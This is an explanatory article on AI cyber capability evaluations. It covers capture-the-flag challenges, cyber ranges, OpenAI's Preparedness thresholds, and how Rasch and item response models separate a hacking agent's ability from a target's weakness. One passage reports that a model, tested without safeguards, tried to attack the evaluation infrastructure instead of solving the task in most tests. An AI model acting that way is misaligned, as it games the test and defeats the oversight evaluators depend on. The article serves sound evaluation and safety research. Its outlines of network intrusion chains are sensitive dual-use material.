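# Separating Agent Hacking Ability from Target Weakness in Cyber Capability Evaluations

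## Why a successful hack measures two things at once

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well an AI system can break into computers, or carry out part of a break-in, under controlled conditions. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own. The results inform decisions about who may use a model and with what safeguards, and sometimes about whether its developer should keep training it.

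The tests have changed quickly. Irregular, which builds them for laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic, described the sequence in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. Researchers began with multiple-choice questions, then used puzzles from hacking competitions, then tasks that isolate one skill, such as exploiting a known type of flaw. Most recently, they have used scenarios in which the AI system must link many such tasks together. Irregular attributes the latest change to newer models having solved most of the existing tasks, including those rated hard. The company sells the replacement tests, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

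### Agents, targets and scores

The solver in an evaluation is the person, team or AI agent that attempts the task. An agent includes the AI model, the scaffold (the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions), the tools themselves, and a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads and writes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats the model and scaffold together as the system under test. The scaffold's search strategy and error handling contribute so much to performance that any estimate of the model's ability partly reflects the scaffold. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to achieve this.

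The solver attempts a target, which consists of a test system, a goal, the starting access and the information that the solver receives. A run is one attempt by one solver at one target. Many targets are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, self-contained puzzles in which the solver proves success by recovering a secret string, the "flag". Cybench, a widely used benchmark, consists of 40 CTF challenges. A cyber range is a larger target, a simulated network in which the solver has to chain several steps to reach a goal, for instance by getting into one machine, finding credentials there and using them to enter the next. AISI's study used two ranges, a corporate network with 32 steps and an industrial control system with 7.

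Scoring a CTF challenge is simple because the solver either produces the flag or does not. On a range, evaluators can also count the steps completed. In AISI's tests on the corporate network, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

Evaluators combine several runs into one figure in different ways. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 evaluation of an OpenAI model, reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of scenarios, but for a set of 22 smaller challenges it reports that the model solved 20 at least once. These two measures are not comparable, because an agent that succeeds in only 20% of its runs at a challenge has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries.

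### One score, two explanations

Suppose that two laboratories each announce that their agent solved its target in 9 of 10 runs. The first laboratory's agent, A, attacked a fully patched company network and started without a password. The second laboratory's agent, B, attacked a network where an administrator had left a password in a shared folder. The announcements are word for word the same. Now suppose that an outside tester gets hold of both agents and both networks and runs the two missing combinations. The figures are invented:

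| | Patched network | Network with exposed password |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agent B | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The two agents are easy to tell apart in the full table, but each laboratory had only one cell of it, and both cells contained the same number.

Repeating the test gives a more precise success rate but does not separate the agent's ability from the target's weakness. Nine successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to almost 100% for the true success rate, and 900 successes in 1,000 runs would narrow it to between 88% and 92%. The narrower range still describes only one agent on one target. Because a success rate reflects the gap between the agent's ability and the target's difficulty, a weak agent on an easy target can have the same rate as a strong agent on a hard one.

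Real targets are harder to rank by eye than the two networks, where any security professional could see which was the weak one. Irregular sorted the challenges in FrontierCyber, its set of tests on real software and hardware, into tiers of difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6 Astra, solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite. The small differences for GPT-5.6 Sol may be due to chance, and so may GPT-6 Astra's higher score on Hard than on Medium. Still, the three lower labels were a poor guide to which challenges these two agents would fail.

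### What makes a target difficult

The difficulty of a target depends on what the solver has to achieve, where it starts, what it knows and which defences are running. Changing any of these gives the solver a different target, even if every machine stays the same, so calling a network secure or insecure is too imprecise for an evaluation.

A range that AISI calls Zero Energy, which two OpenAI models solved in every completed run, shows how much such a description has to include. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, set out its terms:

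- The goal was administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of a fictional company's network, which the agent had to prove by recovering one particular password hash (a scrambled form of a password).
- The agent started from a machine with access to the network but with no credentials for the company's domains.
- It received the objective and no other information.
- Automated protection was running on the individual machines, but no security staff or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly inside the simulation.

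Defenders who could disconnect a suspicious machine would have made this a different target, and probably a much harder one. Starting with a stolen employee password would have made it easier. Difficulty also depends on the goal, since reading one employee's mail is usually less work than taking over the domain. So a claim such as "the agent can compromise a hardened corporate network" is incomplete unless it specifies the defenders, the agent's starting access, and the goal.

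Information is the easiest of the four to overlook because it doesn't appear in the network diagram. Cybench's 40 challenges come in an unguided version and a version that leads the solver through subtasks. Both versions use the same software and flags, but the guided solver doesn't have to work out what to try next, which is often most of the work in hacking. Stanford AIMS Lab lists the two as separate testing conditions and warns that a model's measured ability can shift substantially between such conditions.

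### Planted weaknesses and environment faults

Most test systems contain a weakness that someone planted deliberately. The designer of a CTF challenge writes a flawed program that gives up the flag when the flaw is exploited, and the designer of a range lays out a path from the first machine to the last. These weaknesses are part of the target, and the designer has at least a rough idea of how hard they are to find and use.

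An environment fault is an unintended property of the test system that makes the goal easier, harder or impossible to reach. A typo in a firewall rule can open a route that the designers thought was blocked, making a modest agent look skilled. A service that crashes at start-up can block the only route to the goal, and a faulty scoring script can reject the correct flag. Either fault makes a skilled agent look incapable, and the score doesn't distinguish its failures from those of an agent that lacked the skill to succeed.

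An agent's skill is harder to separate from faults in the range when the designers planted no path. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulated a small and weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers of Zero Energy left no deliberate route to compromise. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to find out whether models can discover a path on their own in a network whose design had passed a security review. Every successful attack on such a range uses something that nobody planted, but some of these successes still demonstrate the ability that the evaluators wanted to test. An agent does so if it finds an unknown flaw in a commercial product that the range runs, because real companies run the same product with the same flaw. An error in how the simulation was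 wired exists only in that simulation. Zero Energy also had an error of this kind. Zorz quotes AISI's acknowledgement that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended.

A capable agent may look for faults of this kind, so evaluators can't treat them as random noise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gave agents a chance to attack the infrastructure around an evaluation instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. When an agent that makes such attempts reports success, evaluators need to know whether it defeated the intended target or the infrastructure around it.

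### Thresholds written in terms of hardened systems

The distinction between agent ability and target weakness would matter less if evaluations were used only to rank agents, because a comparison between two agents that attack the same faulty range may still be valid. But developers also use the results to decide whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, and at least one major laboratory's threshold refers to the strength of the systems under attack.

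OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Hardened systems are those whose owners have closed known weaknesses and added defences. For "Critical", either of two conditions is enough:

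- The model, equipped with tools and with no person stepping in to help, can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know of) of every degree of severity, and can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- The model can devise and carry out novel attack strategies from end to end "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal".

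This wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI repeated it almost unchanged in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August, and again on 1 September. Between those dates, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework further.

The safeguards OpenAI must apply depend on these phrases. A model at the High level needs robust safeguards before release. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it paused internal activities with the model if they did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

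In gathering evidence for this conclusion, OpenAI faced the same problem of separating the agent's ability from the target's weakness. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for known vulnerabilities. But published vulnerabilities may appear in a model's training data, which would make the test easier for that model. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 more recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Experts also had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. Each step made it harder to attribute Astra's success to a weak target.

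The framework's threshold table does not specify how hardened a system must be to count, or how much separates "reasonably hardened" from "hardened". In another post, *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI described the High level in terms of "well-defended systems", which may or may not mean the same thing. To apply such a threshold, an evaluator has to judge how well defended a test target is compared with the real systems the threshold refers to. An undetected fault in the test range distorts that judgement. If the fault makes the range easier, a developer may halt work on a model that could not breach a properly defended network. If it blocks an attack that should have worked, the developer may release a model that could breach such a network.

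### The remedy from school testing

Examiners faced this problem long before anyone tested an AI agent. A pupil who scores 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who scores 80% on an easy exam, so an examining board that writes new questions every year cannot compare pupils from different years by their percentages alone. Comparing averages does not solve the problem either, because this year's average may be higher due to better pupils or easier questions.

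Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, worked on the problem in the 1950s with data from reading tests for schoolchildren and intelligence tests for the Danish army, and published his solution in a book in 1960. Rasch's model gives every person a number for ability and every question a number for difficulty, both on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service in the United States, had set out a related theory in 1952, in which questions may also differ in how sharply they separate stronger from weaker candidates. Their work grew into item response theory, part of psychometrics, the field of mental measurement. Its models are called latent-trait models because the ability is hidden and has to be inferred from the answers.

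José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, argued for bringing this way of thinking to AI. In *AI Evaluation* (2014), he contrasted the usual practice of scoring a system on the tasks it was built for with the less common practice of describing it by its abilities. A 2017 journal article developed the argument. According to the summary in *Just aware enough* (2026), testing on tasks suits specialised systems, while more general systems call for measuring abilities.

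Hacking agents built on general-purpose models fall on the general side of that division. A bank that wants to know whether an agent can get into its network needs only permission to run the agent against a faithful copy, not a theory of ability. A developer deciding on a release needs to know about thousands of networks that no evaluator will test, and can learn about them from a success on one range only by estimating how that range compares with the rest.

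Such an estimate requires a larger version of the invented table of two agents and two networks. Stanford AIMS Lab calls this table the response matrix, with a row for each solver, a column for each target and the outcome in each cell. The lab's matrix for Cybench has 8 rows and 40 columns, far smaller than the records of an examining board with thousands of candidates. Unlike a pupil's earlier answers in an exam, an agent's early moves on a live network can change how hard the rest of the task is. The standard models don't account for this, because they assume that each target has one fixed difficulty for everyone.

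## How one model estimates ability and difficulty together

In the Rasch model, each solver in the response matrix has an ability, θ, and each target has a difficulty, b. If P is the chance that a run succeeds, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The fraction P / (1 − P) is the odds of success, so an agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs has odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is measured in logits. Even odds are 0 logits, odds of 4 to 1 are 1.39 logits, and odds of 1 to 4 are −1.39 logits. Solving for P gives P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 when ability is far below difficulty to near 1 when it is far above. An agent with ability θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success against a target with difficulty b = 0, a 50% chance against b = 1 and a 12% chance against b = 3.

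One extra logit of ability multiplies an agent's odds of success by about 2.7 on every target. The gain in percentage points depends on the starting success rate. An extra logit raises a 50% success rate to 73%, but a 95% rate only to 98%.

The formula contains only the difference between θ and b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged. Whoever fits the model therefore has to choose a zero point, and may also choose a different unit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart in the US government, uses a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten and one logit is about 174 points. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, CAISI (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds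 of success on any given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The tasks came from five domains, only one of which was cyber.

### Two agents and two targets

Suppose that two agents attempt the same two targets many times, with these invented success rates (log-odds in brackets):

| | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% (1.39) | 50% (0) |
| Agent B | 50% (0) | 20% (−1.39) |

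Agent A is 1.39 logits ahead of agent B on both X and Y, and Y is 1.39 logits harder than X for both agents. With the zero set at the difficulty of X, the whole table reduces to b = 0 for X, b = 1.39 for Y, θ = 1.39 for A and θ = 0 for B.

A has a 50% success rate on Y, and B has the same rate on X. The other two cells, A on X and B on Y, show that Y is the harder target.

Three numbers are enough to describe the four cells, so the fourth cell tests the model. If B had solved Y in 45% of its runs, A's lead would have been 1.39 logits on X and 0.20 on Y, and no single pair of abilities would have fitted both. If nobody had run B on Y, the model would have predicted a 20% solve rate. CAISI made this kind of prediction for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it ran on only some of the 285 challenges in a CTF benchmark. It used the fitted model to estimate a score of 32% on the full set.

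The percentages in the table also differ by a constant 30 points, but only because of the figures chosen. If A solves an easier target in 95% of runs, a constant gap in logits predicts that B solves it in 83%. If A solves a target in only 20% of runs, subtracting 30 points would give B a success rate of −10%.

### Fitting the model to real runs

Real success rates come from a handful of runs, and luck moves each of them, so usually no set of abilities and difficulties reproduces the table exactly. Maximum likelihood picks the set that makes the observed results most probable. If a solver succeeded in k of its n runs at a target, the quantity to maximise is

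log-likelihood = Σ [k ln P + (n − k) ln(1 − P)]

where the sum covers every cell of the matrix and P comes from the Rasch formula. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, a study of coding agents, use this form for repeated attempts. They spell out its assumption that the runs in a cell are independent and share the same chance of success. A cell without runs adds nothing to the sum, which is why the method can cope with gaps in the matrix.

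The search for the maximum is simple enough to follow by hand. With ten runs in each cell of the table of A and B, A succeeds 8 times on X and 5 times on Y, and B succeeds 5 times on X and 2 times on Y.

1. Set every ability and difficulty to 0. The model then predicts a 50% chance everywhere, or 10 successes in 20 runs for each agent.
2. Compare with the results. A succeeded 13 times, three more than predicted, and B succeeded 7 times, three fewer. A's ability has to go up and B's down.
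3. Work out the size of the step by dividing the surplus by the sum of n × P × (1 − P) over the agent's cells, here 5. A moves to 0.6 and B to −0.6.
4. Do the same for the targets. Solvers beat X 13 times and Y 7 times, so X moves to −0.6 and Y to 0.6.
5. Recalculate the predictions and repeat. A's ability goes to 0.67, then 0.69, and stays there.

A ends at 0.69 and B at −0.69, a gap of 1.39 logits, as before. The procedure stops when the predicted number of successes equals the actual number for every agent and every target. So if all agents attempt all targets equally often, an agent's Rasch ability depends only on how many successes it had, not on which targets they came from.

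If an agent succeeds in every run, the search never stops, because a higher ability always fits the results a little better and no finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists. The invented table of the patched network and the exposed password has the same problem, although neither agent had a perfect record. Agent A never failed on the easy network and agent B never succeeded on the hard one, so the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two agents' estimated abilities grows.

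Bayesian methods avoid this by adding a prior, a distribution of the values that seem plausible before anyone looks at the runs. For example, Ge and colleagues tried a weak prior for a new agent's ability, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 logits. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each value is after the runs. An agent with a perfect record then gets a high but finite ability estimate. That estimate depends partly on the prior, and may depend on it heavily when there are few runs.

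Analysts can summarise the posterior in several ways. The quickest is to find its peak. Markov chain Monte Carlo is slower and draws thousands of sets of abilities and difficulties in proportion to their plausibility. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior as closely as possible. Ge and colleagues used variational inference with hierarchical priors, so the data also determined how widely abilities and difficulties spread.

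The choice of estimation method matters less than one might expect on large datasets. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 12 language models' answers to 41,871 benchmark questions. Maximum likelihood and variational inference each predicted 72% of held-out results correctly, and Markov chain Monte Carlo predicted 71%. A version that used neural networks to estimate the same quantities reached 80%. The questions were not hacking targets, however, and cyber evaluations usually have far fewer items. Estimates can also be less reliable when there are few solvers and many items. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem.

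### Where the uncertainty intervals come from

A maximum-likelihood interval is narrower when the log-likelihood falls more sharply on either side of its peak. With ten runs per cell, the 95% interval for the gap between A and B is −0.02 to 2.79 logits. This includes zero, so forty runs in total are not quite enough to establish that A is better. With 100 runs per cell and the same success rates, the interval narrows to between 0.94 and 1.83 logits.

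In a Bayesian analysis, the interval is the range that contains 95% of the posterior. In a third method, the bootstrap, the analyst resamples the real results with replacement, refits the model, and repeats this hundreds of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. If the analyst resamples only the runs, the interval reflects chance variation within the chosen targets. Resampling the targets as well also accounts for chance in which targets were chosen, and usually gives a wider interval. All three methods assume the Rasch formula is correct, so their intervals don't account for the possibility that it is wrong.

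### Targets that need more than one number

The basic model assumes that all targets separate strong from weak solvers equally sharply. The two-parameter model instead multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a discrimination parameter, a, that varies by target, so the log-odds of success are a(θ − b). An agent whose ability is one logit above a target's difficulty succeeds in 88% of runs if a = 2, but in only 62% if a = 0.5. A challenge that requires one obscure technique, which a solver either knows or doesn't, would probably have a high a. A large network where a weak agent can happen to find credentials that a strong one misses would have a low a.

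With the extra number, which of two targets is harder can depend on the agent. Suppose one target has a = 0.5 and b = 0, and another has a = 2 and b = 0.5. An agent with θ = −1 succeeds in 38% of runs at the first and 5% at the second. For an agent with θ = 2, the rates are 73% and 95%, so the order reverses. The two-parameter model also typically needs more solvers to give reliable estimates, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes. CAISI kept to one parameter because the simpler model was easier to use and predicted well.

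Two more parameters set limits on the success rate. Zhou and colleagues use the full four-parameter form:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The lower limit, c, is the success rate of a solver with no relevant skill. Adding c and fixing d at 1 gives the three-parameter model, which examiners use for multiple-choice questions because pupils can guess the answer. Solvers are very unlikely to guess a long random flag, so c is close to zero for most CTF challenges. It is higher if a routine text search would find the flag in a file, or if the solver only has to state whether a program is vulnerable.

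The upper limit, d, which Zhou and colleagues call feasibility, is the success rate of a perfect solver. If the only route to the goal goes through a service that crashes at start-up in one run out of five, d is 0.8. Without this parameter, those crashes would count as difficulty, and the model would predict that a good enough agent could overcome them. With limits of 0.1 and 0.8, an agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds in 45% of runs, so b is no longer the ability at which an agent has a 50% chance of success.

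### Ranges scored step by step

The steps of a range usually come in a fixed order, so treating each one as a separate target would be a mistake. An agent that gets stuck after step 9 of 32 has failed only at step 10, because it never reached steps 11 to 32.

A sequential model gives each step its own difficulty and counts an agent's attempt at a step only if the agent completed the one before. The chance of finishing the range is then the product of the chances at each step, so small differences in ability can produce large differences in the chance of finishing. In an imaginary range of 32 equally hard steps, an agent with a 95% chance at each step finishes in 19% of runs. One more logit of ability raises the chance per step to 98% and the chance of finishing to 54%. Other models score the total directly. Ge and colleagues name the graded response model and the partial credit model, which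 psychometricians developed for exam answers that earn partial marks.

The published results for AISI's ranges are mostly averages. In AISI's study of seven models up to February 2026, the best single run on the 32-step corporate network, which AISI calls The Last Ones, reached 22 steps. On the 7-step industrial control system, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps and never got past 3. By July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had completed the whole corporate network in one of its ten runs, according to a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and 28.5 for the most capable US models.

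These averages rank the agents, but they are hard to convert into ability. An agent that stops at step 17 in every run can have the same average as one that sometimes finishes but often stops early. A six-step lead may reflect a small difference in ability if those steps are easy, or a large one if they include the hardest step in the range. Knowing each step's difficulty would resolve this, but estimating it requires the number of runs that reached the step and the number that completed it, which the averages leave out.

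### Whose ability the model measures

The rows of the response matrix are agents, so θ describes an AI model together with its scaffold. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which fits a one-parameter model to agents, warns that the difficulty estimates may also reflect more than the difficulty of the task, including how strict the grading is and whether the task is feasible at all.

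Ge and colleagues tried to separate the AI model's contribution from the scaffold's by replacing each agent's ability with the sum of one number for the AI model and one for the scaffold. Suppose AI model A has a total of 1.0 in scaffold S and 0.4 in scaffold T, and AI model B has a total of 0.2 in T. Scaffold S adds 0.6 more than T, so B should reach 0.8 in S, even if nobody has run that combination.

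They tested such predictions on two benchmarks of software and terminal tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. They withheld the results of agents whose AI model and scaffold each appeared in the remaining data, but never together. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a successful attempt receives a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

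| Prediction method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average solve rate of each task | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| AI model plus scaffold | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Rasch model fitted to all results, including the withheld ones | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The split recovered most of the available accuracy, but this is weaker evidence for adding the two numbers. In another test on SWE-bench Verified, the sum scored 0.939, while taking only the larger number or only the smaller each scored 0.937. Three such different rules predict almost equally well, so the data reveal little about how AI model and scaffold combine. Ge and colleagues also caution that the two may stop being independent as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. Their benchmarks all test coding. Hacking agents may behave the same way, but UK AISI and Irregular could not precisely separate the contributions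 of scaffold and model in their joint study of cyber tasks, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

The token budget is also part of the agent. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate on cyber tasks by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds in 5% of runs with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a rise of 2.1 logits, more than the gap between agents A and B, without any change to the AI model.

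There is also no obvious token budget at which the effect ends. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 71 of AISI's CTF challenges with up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten were still improving at the limit, by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Mythos Preview, near the top. UK AISI reports in *More compute, more capability* that no model it tested completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped runs at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could complete it.

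A fixed correction for token budget would not work, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. The gap between two agents can therefore be different at 2 million tokens than at 50 million. The safest course is to give each combination of AI model, scaffold and budget its own row in the matrix, and to report θ only with the budget.

Evaluators don't need a separate run for each token limit. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, so one run with a limit of 50 million also shows whether the agent would have succeeded within 10 million. But rows filled in this way come from the same runs, so the uncertainty intervals have to account for the dependence between them.

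### A fit on 250 security tasks

CWE-bench is a benchmark of 250 tasks in which an agent has to find and repair vulnerabilities that the designers planted in real open-source software. The tasks are defensive, so the agent never has to break into anything. It passes if its repair blocks the designers' exploits and leaves the software working. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) ran each of eleven agents four times on every task, for a total of 11,000 runs. They fitted a Rasch model to the results with the average ability set to zero, using the same likelihood for repeated attempts as Ge and colleagues, and computed their intervals from 300 bootstrap refits.

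The agents fell into three tiers. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success was 77% for the top four agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the remaining five. The top tier is therefore about 0.8 logits above the middle one and 1.5 above the bottom one. The intervals of the top four (Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra) overlap.

Because the matrix was complete, the fit had to rank the agents in the same order as their plain pass rates. It also placed the tasks on the same scale as the agents. Of the 250 tasks, 66 (95% interval 48 to 78) were above the ability of the strongest agent, which means that it should solve each of them less than half the time. On 20 of the tasks, no agent succeeded even once. The results show that those 20 are hard for all eleven agents but cannot show how hard.

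Some of the results fit the Rasch model poorly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar pass rates, 64% and 67%. If one ability per agent and one difficulty per task explained everything, the two agents should also have had mixed results (some passes and some failures in four attempts) on a similar number of tasks. But GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on 44 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 66, a difference probably too large for chance alone. Claude Opus 5.5 also passed 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, while GPT-6 Astra passed 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Each agent seems to have its own strengths, which a single θ per agent can't represent.

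The ability estimates also depend on the test conditions. Each attempt was limited to one hour, and an attempt counted as a failure if the AI model's provider declined the request, for example because of a safety filter. Eight agents shared a scaffold called OpenCode, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each ran in a scaffold that no other model used. For those three agents, the model's effect can't be separated from the scaffold's using this matrix, because each model was tested only in its own scaffold.

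### Joint fits on offensive tasks

For hacking itself, the closest equivalent is CAISI's work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a separate one-parameter fit for cyber, using four benchmarks:

- ExploitBench, with 41 vulnerabilities in the V8 engine;
- the 285 CTF challenges of CTF-Archive Diamond;
- Cybench;
- CVE-Bench.

CAISI estimated the difficulty of every task along with the ability of every model, but it published only the abilities. Readers can see that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Opus 4.6, but not which tasks were too hard for it. Agents had a budget of 1 million tokens on the CTF challenges, with most input tokens given little weight, and 300 messages per task on ExploitBench. Given AISI's findings on budgets, larger ones would probably have raised the ability estimates.

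An earlier analysis, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), also fitted a two-parameter curve to offensive tasks. It used the estimated time a human expert would need as each task's difficulty, so the agents' results did not affect it.

CAISI's scores also show that a single cyber ability can hide differences between skills. Mythos Preview led clearly on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, capturing 57% of the available flags to GPT-5.5's 41%. On the CTF challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 66%, a difference within the margin of error. The distance between the two models on one scale therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind go into the fit. *Position* (2025) describes a version of item response theory with several abilities per solver, which could keep such skills separate. It also stresses that θ is defined by the chosen statistical model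 and differs from observed accuracy, so two analysts with the same runs may report different abilities if they use different statistical models.

In their joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so they gave the estimate a wider interval than those for other models. The extra width accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is much better or worse at other kinds of hacking than at writing exploits for a browser engine.

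## When the data cannot tell a strong agent from a weak target

Software that fits a Rasch model usually returns an ability for every agent, even when the results contain no information about how two of those agents compare. The reason lies in the Rasch formula, where a constant, c, added to every ability and every difficulty cancels out:

(θ + c) − (b + c) = θ − b

Changing c leaves the predictions, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged, so no number of runs can distinguish one value of c from another. The results determine only the gaps between solvers and targets.

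The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) lists three ways to fix the positions of abilities and difficulties on the scale. The analyst can make the abilities or the difficulties average zero, fix one agent or target at a chosen value, or use a prior centred on zero. If the abilities average zero, an ability of 0 means average among the agents in that fit, so adding two strong agents lowers every other agent's number even though those agents have not got worse. Fixing one target avoids this as long as the target stays unchanged. Another option is to tie the scale to the time human experts need for the targets.

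Shifting every estimate by the same constant doesn't affect comparisons. Comparisons become unreliable when the estimates for one part of the data can shift without the rest.

### Designs that cannot separate the two

The simplest such design is one agent on one target. A success rate of 90% means the agent's ability is 2.2 logits above the target's difficulty. An ability of 4 and a difficulty of 1.8 fit this result perfectly, and so do an ability of 0 and a difficulty of −2.2.

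Testing more agents on more targets does not necessarily separate agent ability from target difficulty. Suppose agents A and B attempt targets 1 and 2, while agents C and D attempt targets 3 and 4. The results show how far A is ahead of B, and how far C is ahead of D. But no run pairs a member of one group with a member of the other, so adding 3 logits to the abilities of C and D and to the difficulties of targets 3 and 4 changes no prediction. C could therefore be far better or far worse than A. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives a numerical example. A system with ability 2 faces only targets of difficulty 1, and a system with ability −0.5 faces only targets of difficulty −1.5. Both succeed 73% of the time, although their abilities are 2.5 logits apart.

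A Bayesian fit can hide the problem because the prior pulls the estimates for both groups towards zero. The output then shows the groups as about equally able, without a warning that this comparison came from the prior.

A similar problem appears on a real leaderboard. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, split the abilities of 166 agents on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified into contributions from the AI model, the scaffold and the particular pairing. Of the 111 AI models, 93 appeared in only one scaffold. In the full data, scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability, but Bulut warns that for most agents the prior largely determined the split. Bulut then repeatedly removed agents whose AI model or scaffold appeared in only one combination. Among the 35 agents that remained, the scaffold's share was 14%, with an interval from 2% to 39%, so even this well-connected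 part of the leaderboard was too small to show how much scaffolds contribute.

### Anchor targets and shared solvers

Two separate groups need a link, and either a target or a solver can provide it:

| Design | First group | Link | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | A and B attempt targets 1 and 2 | None | C and D attempt targets 3 and 4 |
| Anchor target | A and B attempt targets 1 and 2 | All four agents also attempt target 5 | C and D attempt targets 3 and 4 |
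| Shared solver | A and B attempt targets 1 and 2 | Agent E attempts targets 1 to 4 | C and D attempt targets 3 and 4 |

An evaluator can check a larger matrix by drawing a line from each solver to every target it attempted. The design is connected if the lines form a path between every two solvers. The results along the path also have to be mixed. If the first group always beats the anchor and the second never does, the data show which group is better but not by how much.

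Suppose A solves the anchor in 80% of runs and C in 50%. Subtracting the log-odds removes the anchor's difficulty and puts A ahead by 1.39 logits. Sampling error in both rates makes this gap uncertain. With ten runs each, the 95% interval based on the anchor alone is roughly −0.6 to 3.4 logits, and with 100 runs each it is 0.8 to 2.0.

The anchor must also be equally difficult for both groups. If somebody publishes a solution before C and D are trained, and this makes the anchor one logit easier for them, the fit overrates both by one logit. This error can't be detected with a single anchor, but several anchors may reveal it because they will imply different gaps between the groups.

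*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) links two leaderboards that tested AI models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. One leaderboard recorded whether each answer was right, and the other recorded the probability that the model gave to each option. The paper uses the 22 models that appear on both leaderboards to place the rest on a common scale, separately for each subject.

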